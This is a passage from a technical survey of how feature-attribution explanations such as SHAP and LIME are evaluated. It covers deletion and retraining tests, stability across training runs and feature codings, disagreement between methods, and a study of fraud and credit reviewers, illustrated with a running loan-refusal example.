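Faster programs can't shorten a sufficient reason if the model's decision depends on many features. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 possible problems, and an applicant has 14. Any 10 of the 14 guarantee the refusal, so there are 1,001 sufficient reasons, each with 10 features. All 14 problems are relevant, but none is necessary. The lender could give any of these reasons in the refusal letter, and fixing only one of the listed problems would not get the applicant the loan.

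## Tests of faithfulness on trained models

Unlike sufficient reasons, SHAP and LIME values come with no proof that they guarantee the decision, and a large trained model has no short formula to check them against. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by removing the features with the largest attributions and measuring how much the output changes, or by trying the method on a model whose workings they already know.

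### Removing features in order of importance

In a deletion test, the tester removes features from a case one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score after each step. An insertion test starts with everything removed and puts the features back in the same order. Let x∖k be the case without its k top-ranked features, and x_k the case with only those k features. Then, for a model f with d features:

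deletion score = average of f(x∖k) over k = 0, 1, …, d

insertion score = average of f(x_k) over k = 0, 1, …, d

A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so its deletion score is low and its insertion score is high. Most papers plot the curve and report the area under it, which is nearly the same number. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also describes a version that removes the least important features first, which tests the bottom of the ranking instead of the top.

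Researchers who work with text often use two related measures:

comprehensiveness = average over chosen k of [ f(x) − f(x∖k) ]

sufficiency = average over chosen k of [ f(x) − f(x_k) ]

Delaunay, for example, sets k to 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should weaken the prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone should preserve the prediction.

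Here are the four measures for the refused applicant, if removing a feature means setting it to 0 and k is 1 or 2 in the last two columns:

| Order of importance | Deletion | Insertion | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt, short history | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| High debt, missed payment, short history | 0.325 | 0.475 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Short history, missed payment, high debt | 0.475 | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
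| Average over all orders | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The tests correctly give a worse result to the order that puts the unused feature first, but they depend only on the order. SHAP's 0.25, 0.20 and 0 get the same result as LIME's 0.40, 0.30 and 0, and so would 100, 1 and 0. Passing shows that removing the top-ranked features together in this particular way changes the model's score. It gives no evidence about the sizes of the attributions and little about their signs.

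One alternative that does use the sizes of the attributions is the faithfulness estimate, which *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies to classifiers. It is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the attributions and the changes in prediction when features are perturbed. For the refused applicant, removing each feature alone lowers the score by 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and the correlation between these drops and her SHAP values is 0.999. Correlation ignores any common scale factor, so it is high even though both non-zero SHAP values are less than half the corresponding drops.

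Removing one feature at a time also fails when two features can substitute for each other. If two warning signs are present and either is enough for a refusal, removing the top one changes nothing, so a correct explanation gets a comprehensiveness of zero at k = 1. Its sufficiency is also zero, which is the best possible score, because the top sign alone preserves the decision.

### Inputs the model has never seen

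Removing a feature from a trained model means replacing its value, and the resulting input may resemble nothing in the training data. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this as the standard criticism of deletion tests. If the lender's formula had the extra term −0.3A(1 − C), setting the short history to 0 would lower the applicant's score from 0.8 to 0.5. The drop would come entirely from how the formula scores a kind of applicant the lender has never had, but a tester would conclude that credit history matters.

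Results from El Kacemi and colleagues' legal classifier suggest that the problem is worse for long texts. They fine-tuned LegalBERT with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping, which pushed the model's internal representations of opposite words apart. They then computed KernelSHAP values for 200 test documents and measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness over five training runs, replacing removed word pieces with a mask symbol. When the top 10% of pieces were kept, the penalty raised sufficiency from 0.128 to 0.180 (lower is better), while comprehensiveness hardly changed. A penalty on randomly paired words had the same effect on sufficiency. El Kacemi and colleagues interpret this as a loss of faithfulness.

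The penalty may simply have changed how the model responds to text that is mostly mask symbols, an explanation that fits the reported numbers at least as well. For the model without the penalty, sufficiency was 0.129 with 1% of the pieces kept, 0.128 with 5% and 0.128 with 10%, or about 5, 26 and 51 pieces in a document of 512. If the words SHAP picked were the basis for the prediction, keeping ten times as many should have brought the output closer to the original. The figures look more like the model's response to the mask symbols. The attributions were also rough, since KernelSHAP had only 128 altered copies from which to estimate up to 512 values.

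### Agreement that is built in

Shapley values and LIME coefficients are computed by removing features. If the tester removes features by the same rule, some agreement between the explanation and the test is guaranteed. In the credit model, this can decide which method scores better. The tester can fill in removed features by either the marginal or the conditional rule. The marginal Shapley values rank the missed payment first and high debt second. The conditional ones rank high debt first and the other two features equal, and the missed payment is placed second in the table to break the tie.

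| Ranking under test | Scores as features go, marginal rule | Scores as features go, conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| From marginal Shapley values | 0.80, 0.50, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.55, 0.35 |
| From conditional Shapley values | 0.80, 0.55, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.80, 0.55, 0.55, 0.35 |

Each ranking makes the score fall faster under its own rule. Under the conditional rule, removing the missed payment first doesn't change the score, because the missed payment can still be inferred from the short history. A researcher who favours either method could run the matching test and report that the favoured method did better.

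Scoring the incomplete cases with a second network, like the one Frye and colleagues trained, doesn't avoid the choice. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that, for certain measures of error, the best such network reproduces the conditional rule, so a deletion test that used it would also be a conditional test.

### Retraining after removal

Another way to handle unrealistic inputs is to train a new model on them, as in remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The researcher deletes each case's top-ranked features from both the training and the test data, trains the new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) explains that after ordinary deletion, it is hard to tell whether performance dropped because the features mattered or because the test inputs no longer look like the training data. Retraining addresses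 the second possibility because the new model has trained on inputs with gaps.

ROAR removes features and then measures the accuracy of a new model trained without them. If a lender blanks out missed payments for everyone and retrains, the new model can use credit history, whose recorded values are identical, and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then rate missed payments as unimportant, although the original model depends on them heavily. The method tests whether the removed features hold information about the outcome that the remaining features lack. This helps when deciding which data to collect, but it describes the data rather than the original model.

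A second weakness of ROAR is that the pattern of deleted values can itself reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem with information theory. Suppose an explanation method always ranks debt first for refused applicants and income first for accepted ones. After deletion, refused applicants have a blank in the debt column and accepted applicants have one in the income column, so the retrained model can predict every decision from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, and ROAR gives the explanation a very low score even though it may be excellent.

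Write C for the class, M for the pattern of removal, x′ for the input after the gaps have been filled, and I for the amount of information one thing carries about another. The identity of Rong and colleagues is

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the pattern, and the third is the information the pattern still adds once the filled-in input is known. If every gap holds a special value such as zero, anyone can read the pattern off the input, so the third term is zero and the information leaked by the pattern counts in full.

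Their remedy is to fill the gaps so that the pattern is hard to detect. On images, this made different versions of the test agree much better about which attribution method was best. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, which reduced computation by up to 99%.

### Freight shipments and decision models

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran a deletion test on tabular data with six models: logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and gradient boosting. The models predicted whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air rather than by truck or ship, using 5,964 records and 47 features. For each model, the researchers replaced the top-ranked features with their training averages and measured how much the predicted probability changed.

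| Five features removed | Average change in probability | Range across the six models | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 14.0 to 24.4 | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 9.2 to 23.7 | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 3.5 to 7.2 | 5.2% |

Of the 47 features, 43 are yes/no indicators such as "destination is Zambia", and no shipment has an average value such as 0.07 for one of these. So they repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The changes were then 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features. Random draws keep every indicator at 0 or 1, though a shipment can now have two destinations. They are also close to how SHAP itself fills in absent features, which worsens the test's other fault, its similarity to SHAP's own method.

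With 20 training runs per model, SHAP's ranking beat all 20 random orders in each of the 120 combinations, and the gap was large. But random features are a weak baseline here. Fourteen of the 38 destination countries have fewer than 20 shipments each, and five features picked at random include none of the four numerical ones about 63% of the time, so most random deletions change almost nothing. There also seems to be one ranking per trained model rather than one per shipment. If so, the test shows that SHAP finds the features a model relies on overall, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a single shipment's explanation is right.

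Balfaqih and Arief take the gap as confirmation that disagreements between models' explanations reflect real differences between the models. Beating a random order by a factor of four can't establish that, because a ranking with two of its top five features wrong might also do that well.

Delaunay's audit of language models that choose among fixed answers used a stronger baseline, the leave-one-out method, which scores each word by the drop in probability when that word alone is deleted. The main comparison covered six decision models and 100 texts, of which 60 were sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other and 40 were synthetic emergency-room notes. KernelSHAP and a log-odds version of it both clearly beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness and on the deletion curve. LIME did about as well as the Shapley methods and was slightly ahead on comprehensiveness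 measured in probabilities.

One note shows why leave-one-out performs worse. It describes a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care. The note contains several overlapping signs of a stroke, so deleting any single word changed the probability by less than one percentage point. Leave-one-out's top five words included "glasses", from a remark that the patient wears them for reading. KernelSHAP's top five were "slurred", "ambulance", "sudden", "emergency" and "droop".

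All of these methods computed their attributions by deleting words, and the test also deleted words, so the comparison among them is fairly even, but all their scores are inflated. The results for the two Shapley versions show a faint sign of this built-in agreement between method and test. For all six models, the version computed on probabilities scored slightly higher when comprehensiveness was measured in probabilities, and the version computed on log-odds scored slightly higher when it was measured in log-odds. Neither difference was statistically significant.

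The additive explanation behind these rankings can approximate the model very poorly. On one set of yes/no questions, the weighted sum that KernelSHAP fits explained only about 3% of the variation in the model's probabilities (a median R² of 0.028). Word rankings can evidently be useful even when the words' scores are almost useless for predicting the model's probabilities on partial texts.

Delaunay also compared the top-ranked words with the planted medical signs and with words that human annotators had highlighted. On the one model examined in detail, leave-one-out matched them best, although it did worst on deletion. In the triage notes, about 55% of its top words fell within the sentences describing medical signs, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP. The notes follow a real triage scale but are assembled from templates, and Delaunay warns that high accuracy on them is not evidence that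 a model is ready for a clinic.

### Models whose answers are known

The cleanest test is to compare attributions with how a model actually works. Balfaqih and Arief did this to check their software. For logistic regression explained in log-odds, a formula gives the correct SHAP values, and their KernelSHAP estimates matched these to within 0.000005. The match shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that the marginal value function was the right thing to compute.

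Delaunay added rules to the instructions given to language models. Under a typical rule, the model had to classify a note as urgent if it contained the word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. Some rules had two or three code words, any of which was enough, and others required two together. Delaunay explained only cases where the model had followed the rule, and counted how many of the top-ranked words were code words.

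| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Two together | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

LIME matched KernelSHAP on the deletion measures but missed about half of the code words when any one of three was enough on its own, probably because it gives most weight to copies close to the original text, which usually still contain another code word. A method can therefore do well on the deletion measures and still miss features the model demonstrably responds to. The evidence is narrow, since it rests on the first six cases in which the model followed the rule, for each kind of rule and model, and a code word that overrides everything else is easier to find than the diffuse evidence in a credit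 file.

Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, used ordinary data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Their first experiment used small neural networks trained on the German credit data. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a separate linear formula in each, so the exact weights for any applicant can be read from the network. They varied the number of regions from 11 to 634 and compared the exact feature ranking with those of LIME and KernelSHAP for 50 applicants.

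Agreement fell steadily as the number of regions increased. At 634 regions, on average only 13% of LIME's top five features and 19% of KernelSHAP's were in the correct position. Two random orderings of 20 features would agree on 5% of positions on average, so both methods still did better than chance. Test performance fell behind training performance after about 150 regions, and the most complex networks were so badly overfitted that a careful lender would not have deployed them.

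The main difficulty is that the test compared two different quantities. The weight in the applicant's region is the slope of the score at her own values. A SHAP value is her feature's contribution relative to an average over other people, most of whom fall in other regions. The more regions there are, the less closely the two quantities are related, even if KernelSHAP makes no error.

In their second experiment, Sun and colleagues compared rankings on ten datasets for four kinds of model, using a correlation that gives most weight to the top of the list. On the German credit data, KernelSHAP scored 0.865 for a neural network and 0.444 for a GAM. On a water-toxicity dataset, it scored 0.963 for the network and −0.01 for the GAM. Marginal Shapley values recover a GAM's component functions exactly, up to a constant, so a correlation of about zero must come from a different choice of reference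 value, estimation error or some other mismatch in the set-up. Sun and colleagues conclude that people should not rely on LIME and SHAP to explain high-risk decisions. Their results do show that a person who reads either one as a local slope will often be wrong.

Some studies use an even weaker reference. *TabSHAP* (2026), which attributes a language model's predictions on tabular data to input features, uses the TreeSHAP values of a separately trained boosted tree model as a "proxy ground truth". Two models can make the same predictions from different features, so a faithful explanation of one may differ greatly from a faithful explanation of the other.

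In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small language models from 2023 and 2024 predict bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of a professional licence from three financial tables. The language models' SHAP rankings had almost no relation to those of a boosted tree model on the same data, with average rank correlations of 0.04, 0.15 and −0.19.

In their main comparison, the researchers compared SHAP values with the language models' own accounts. They asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, then checked the answer against the direction in which the feature's SHAP values moved as the feature increased. Random guesses among the three answers would agree about 33% of the time. When the models also had to give a reason, agreement was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 47% for Llama-3.2-3B, 37% for Mistral-7B and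 29% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that these models can't identify what affects their own predictions. That may be true, but the prompt asked about each feature's impact "on the classification task", which could reasonably be a question about bankruptcy rather than about the model itself. The study also treats SHAP as the truth, so it can't show whether SHAP was right. Each SHAP estimate used only four random orders of the features and five background points, and AlMarri and colleagues note that other choices might change the attributions.

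### Signs and sizes

In these studies, rankings by SHAP or LIME usually beat random ones, often by a wide margin. The signs and sizes of the attributions are less reliable. For one air shipment of test kits to Nigeria, Balfaqih and Arief found that SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive contribution for most of the models, while LIME gave it a negative coefficient. Both can be correct, because SHAP compares the quantity with a background population, while LIME's coefficient is a local slope. A manager who saw both charts would probably conclude that one was wrong, and a deletion test could not show that both were correct.

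Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested the size and sign of SHAP values separately in the small language model GPT-2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the probe. They then turned up one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's next-word prediction shifted towards "wonderful" rather than "awful".

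Across 116 features, the size of the average SHAP value had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the shift. The correlation for direction was −0.054, which is not significantly different from zero. For a probe with a hidden layer, the correlations were 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction, and the latter was again not significant. The attribution methods agreed much better with one another than with the interventions.

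These numbers are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look. SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions acted on GPT-2, and the two may use the features differently. The averaging is a bigger problem. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in the background sentences. Both sets were random samples of the same reviews, so that difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. The probe's plain weights, which don't contain this noise, correlated at 0.410 with the direction of the shift. The figure of 0.256 for size may also partly reflect how strongly each feature usually activates, since Xie and Al-Moubayed scaled the interventions to that strength.

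Their results for single sentences avoid the averaging. Among features active in the sentence, SHAP had a weak positive correlation with the direction of the effect, 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other. They also edited sentences in known ways. When they added a clause expressing a feeling to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.520, which suggests that an attribution calculated on a text is a poor guide to what is missing from it.

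None of this conflicts with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that no rule based on SHAP values is guaranteed to beat guessing about whether a score is rising or falling. The theorem covers small changes to a feature and the worst case in a large class of models, whereas deletion tests make large changes and average the results over many cases. Deletion tests also don't measure what an explanation reveals about other people's predictions, which is the subject of Günther and colleagues' results.

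A method can pass one test completely and fail the other, as it does for the customer with x = 0.5. If a tester replaces her x with values drawn at random from past customers, her score falls by 0.5 on average, whether the lender's model is x or 2 − 6x². Her SHAP value of 0.5 predicts that drop exactly, but she can't tell from it whether raising or lowering x would increase her score.

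## Stability and agreement of attributions

Researchers who have no formula to check an attribution against often ask whether it stays the same when something else changes. They use words such as "stability" and "agreement" for four different comparisons:

| What changes | What stays the same | Typical measure | When a difference is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant, slightly | Model and method | Change in the attributions divided by change in the features | The model treats the two applicants alike |
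| The model, retrained with another random seed | Applicant and method | Overlap of the top k features | The two models compute the score in the same way |
| The coding of a feature, such as age in years or in bands | Applicant and method | Change in that feature's attribution, compared with the change from a plain rerun | The new coding keeps all the information and the model's behaviour |
| The explanation method | Applicant and model | Rank correlation, or share of matching signs | The two methods claim to measure the same thing |

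Rank correlation compares two complete orderings of the features. It is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n features without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

Top-k overlap is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. Some studies use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two top-five lists that share three features have an overlap of 3/5 = 0.60 but a Jaccard similarity of 3/7 = 0.43.

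None of these measures alone can show that something is wrong. If the refused applicant clears her debt, her marginal Shapley values change from 0.25, 0.20 and 0 to 0.15, −0.20 and 0. The second value changes a lot, but her score also falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

Retraining can produce an even larger change. Suppose one training run produces the lender's formula and another produces the stand-in that uses credit history in place of missed payments. The two formulas agree on every past applicant's score. The marginal values are 0.25, 0.20 and 0 for the first formula and 0, 0.20 and 0.25 for the second, so the rank correlation is −1. Each list is exactly right for its own formula, because the two formulas use different features.

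If two attributions for the same model disagree, at least one of them is wrong or measures something different. For the lender's formula, the marginal and conditional Shapley values have a rank correlation of 0 even though both are calculated correctly, because the conditional values also reflect what can be inferred about missed payments from a short history.

### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-one of them (84%) had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one thought attribution sizes could not be compared across methods, so they looked mainly at the top features, their order and their signs.

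A SHAP value and a LIME slope can have opposite signs when both are correct, as they did for the quantity of test kits shipped to Nigeria, so a difference in sign can also mislead people. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would trust the prediction only if it came with the first explanation.

In a separate survey, 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work described how they resolved them. Seven had a personal rule, such as choosing the method with the best documentation, five had no method, and two tried to measure fidelity. The 86% that people often quote from the paper combines the first two groups, which total 12 people.

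Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on data that included German credit applications. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues later explained this pattern. For a linear model, the first pair gives each feature's weight, and the second gives the weight times the feature's value. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different quantities.

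### Retraining the model

Balfaqih and Arief trained each of their six freight models 100 times and, for the first 20 runs, ranked the 47 features by average absolute SHAP value. Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.917 between runs, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree ensembles. The tree ensembles were more stable at the top of the ranking. Their top five features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, so two runs typically shared more than four of the five. A small neural network reached only 0.38, or fewer than three shared features. Most of the 47 features have little effect on the tree ensembles' predictions, so noise changes the order of the lower ranks and reduces the correlation without affecting the features that people would act on.

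The average top-five similarity between different kinds of model was 0.44, although their accuracies were within four percentage points of one another. Logistic regression and the smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination, while the trees and the largest network relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. Faithful attributions should show this difference.

The differences between runs could have several causes, because each new seed changed the training records, the shipments to explain and the background data as well as the model. KernelSHAP also sampled only 400 coalitions of the 47 features, so part of the variation may be sampling error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a refused credit applicant whose explanation varied substantially when the same procedure was rerun, and attributes such variation to both sampling and retraining. Rerunning SHAP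 on one fixed model would separate the effect of sampling from that of retraining.

Padi and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between seeds in their student models, partly because of how they set up the comparison. Their boosted trees used every row and every feature at each step, so the seed affected only which students were in the training data. Each seed's ranking was an average over five such splits, and the next seed reused four of them. Even so, rankings from different single splits agreed almost as closely, which is plausible with 13 features and at least hundreds of thousands of answers. Padi and colleagues note that they did not test whether the attributions for an individual student were stable, although these are the attributions a teacher would see.

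In one of Padi and colleagues' datasets, duplicate rows had leaked the prediction target into a feature measuring recent accuracy. SHAP ranked that feature first of 13, but fifth after they removed the duplicates. Retraining with new seeds could not have exposed the leak, because every run used the same faulty file.

Checking whether attributions agree on an individual case requires comparing them directly. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares pairs of similarly accurate models that predict the same class for the same input, and measures how many top features they share. It warns that low overlap does not prove that two models work differently.

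*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them without ties can be both stable across training runs and faithful to the model. Some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first of two correlated features, and others produce one that relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same across runs must therefore be wrong about one of these models.

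When two features are correlated, boosting can make one look much more important than the other just because the first tree happened to split on it. That feature absorbs most of the signal the two share, leaving less for the other in later trees. In an idealised version of boosting, Caraker and colleagues find that the favoured feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation, or about 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. In random forests, which build their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

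They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their lending example, a model's main feature could be income after one training run and debt-to-income ratio after the next. They liken a report that names income as the main reason to a coin flip. That comparison fits the training process, but the lender makes its decisions with one trained model. The theorem doesn't prevent a faithful explanation of that model.

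### Recoding a feature

Age in years and age in months hold the same information. If a lender changes the unit and adjusts the model to match, every marginal Shapley value stays the same, because the model still gives the same score to every combination of feature values. Grouping ages into bands can change the Shapley values, because nobody can recover an exact age from a band.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained boosted trees on census records from Virginia to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They then grouped age into bands and retrained the model. When age had ranked first in the SHAP ranking, it often fell three to five places, and for some people it moved by as many as 20. The data had only eight features, so the ranking must have counted each category, such as each occupation, separately.

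Much of this change probably reflects a real difference in how the model uses age. A model that sees only "under 50" can't distinguish a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old, so it has less use for age. Age became more important as the number of bands grew, which fits this explanation. Merging racial categories similarly moved importance from race to other features. A lender could exploit this by choosing a coding that makes a protected feature look unimportant.

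In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on US census data and kept it fixed. He then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest. He explained predictions for 120 people using 3, 5 or 10 bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. He also reran each explanation method with a new seed and no banding, to measure how much its explanations varied with the seed alone.

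The typical change in SHAP's attribution to age was 2.4 to 59 times the noise. These ratios are large partly because the noise was tiny. The largest typical change was only 0.0215, or about two percentage points of probability. The feature rankings hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 and typically the same top three features. LIME's change exceeded its noise in only two of the six conditions, but LIME was about five times as noisy as SHAP when Patel put both on a common scale.

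Patel also proves that the SHAP comparison involves two different inputs. SHAP combines the person's values with background values, and rounding the ages before or after this step gives the same rows. Banding the ages is therefore equivalent to explaining the original forest for a person of another age against a background of rounded ages. With three bands of equal width, the model receives an age of 29.2 for everyone under 41.3, so SHAP correctly gives a 20-year-old a different attribution after banding.

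Recoding a feature without losing information can still change the attributions if it changes the number of columns. Suppose the lender stores the payment record in two columns, "missed payment" and "clean record". The program adds the 0.4 only if the first is 1, the second is 0 and debt is high. Every real applicant gets the same score as before. But with a problem-free applicant as the baseline, the Shapley calculation now splits the 0.4 among three columns instead of two. The attribution to high debt falls from 0.30 to 0.1 + 0.4/3 = 0.233, and the combined attribution to the two payment columns rises from 0.40 to 0.467.

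Treating the columns of one feature as a single player from the start fixes this problem, but adding up their attributions afterwards, as Hwang and colleagues do for race, does not. Patel avoided the problem by giving SHAP and LIME 12 features, although the forest received 106 columns.

### Stability bands

Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, take their meaning of "stable" from game theory. A division of credit is stable if no coalition of features gets less than it could earn alone. They report the range of credit that each feature can have in a stable division. If a feature never adds less when more features are already present, its range is

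from v(i) to v(all) − v(all except i)

where v is zero for the empty coalition. Delbianco and Tohmé apply this to the variance of a model's predictions over many cases, but the formula also works for the refused applicant. Measured from the average score of 0.35, her missed payment has a band from 0.20 to 0.30 and her high debt one from 0.15 to 0.25. Any pair of values in these bands that adds up to 0.45 is stable. The Shapley values, 0.25 and 0.20, are at the centres, as Delbianco and Tohmé prove for any game in which no interaction involves more than two features.

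Each band is 0.10 wide, the size of the joint part of her score. The width shows how much the credit depends on how one divides the interaction. It is not a margin of error for retraining, because a new training run could produce the stand-in and give the missed payment zero credit. The bands also exclude 0.60 and 0.50, the amounts her score would fall if one problem or the other were removed.

In a linear model of phone prices, the main camera's band was 4.5% to 8.9% of the variance in predictions. Its share of the average absolute attributions was above that band for both SHAP (12.6%) and LIME (14.8%), so Delbianco and Tohmé call those explanations unstable. But variance depends on squared effects and these attributions do not, so exact SHAP values could easily fall outside a band for variance without misdescribing the model.

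Some models have no stable division of credit among their features. In a boosted model of retail orders, every division left some coalition of features short by at least 61% of the total variance. In such cases, Delbianco and Tohmé report the divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. For six of the 15 features in the retail model, the Shapley value fell outside the range of credit that these divisions give the feature.

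### Averaging and voting

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports that SHAP ranked the features differently across several accurate models of 10,000 simulated credit scores. It recommends using a collection of explanations for more stable results. Whether this helps depends on what varies within the collection. Averaging repeated runs of one method on one model reduces sampling error because every run estimates the same numbers.

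Caraker and colleagues average importance over retrained models and report features as tied when the average can't separate them. If the difference in importance between two features has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of σ across models, they recommend using at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models. That is 11 models if Δ is half of σ, and 271 if Δ is a tenth of σ. No number of models is enough to separate features that are truly interchangeable.

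Suppose half of the lender's training runs produce its formula and half produce the stand-in. The average attributions across runs are 0.125 for the missed payment, 0.20 for high debt and 0.125 for the short history. High debt ranks first in these averages, although it ranks second in both models. By additivity, the averages are the exact Shapley values of a model that averages the two formulas. They would be faithful if the lender used that combined model, but they describe neither formula correctly.

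Balfaqih and Arief advise logistics teams to act on features that rank highest in every model and to treat the others as hypotheses. This is sensible for deciding what matters in freight, but in a refusal letter it could hide the main reason, because missed payments rank highest under the lender's formula but not under the stand-in.

Averaging across methods is harder to defend. The applicant's Shapley value for high debt is 0.20, and her score would fall by 0.50 without the debt. The mean of these two numbers, 0.35, is neither the debt's share of the difference between her score and the average score nor the effect of clearing the debt.

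A majority vote among attribution methods can fail because the methods share an assumption. The conditional Shapley values (0.117, 0.217 and 0.117) and the corrected logic-based scores, when checked only on past applicants (1/6, 2/3 and 1/6), come from very different formulas, but they rank the columns identically and both credit a column that the model ignores. They agree because both leave out applicants with a missed payment and a long history. A vote among these two methods and the marginal values would favor the two that share this omission.

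The lender can settle that disagreement by running its formula on all eight combinations of the three features, which shows that changing credit history never changes the score.

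## Usefulness to reviewers and to the people affected

An attribution can be faithful to the model and still be useless. To be useful, it has to help a fraud analyst make better decisions or give a refused applicant information she can act on.

### Fraud and risk reviewers

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published an experiment on whether Shapley values help people who review a model's scores. Thirty-seven people reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, covering card-payment fraud, two kinds of credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. They saw the data on each case, a score from a logistic regression or a boosted tree model and, except in control cases, an explanation showing the four largest attributions. They judged whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

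The attributions came from eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in absent features. Cases were randomised, and reviewers didn't know which version they were seeing. In the table, accuracy and confidence are odds ratios relative to cases with no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Source of the absent features' values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
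|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average of every feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Evenly spread random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Past cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Past cases, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Similar past cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Invented cases with a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
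| Past cases with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanations reliably improved reviewers' accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. When each feature is drawn separately, the standard error is consistent with an odds ratio from about 0.81 to 1.74. If reviewers got 80% of cases right without explanations, they would get between 77% and 87% right with these, so a useful improvement is still possible. For the ordinary marginal version, the same calculation gives 68% to 81%, which leaves little room for a benefit. The explanations didn't save time either, as median review times were between 0% and 16% longer with them.

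Reviewers' confidence did rise. Someone who would report strong confidence in 40% of cases without an explanation would report it in about 51% with a conditional one. But the study's explainer networks were least accurate for the two versions that raised confidence most, so those charts were the most likely to show the wrong main feature. The networks' top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the version based on invented cases, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six.

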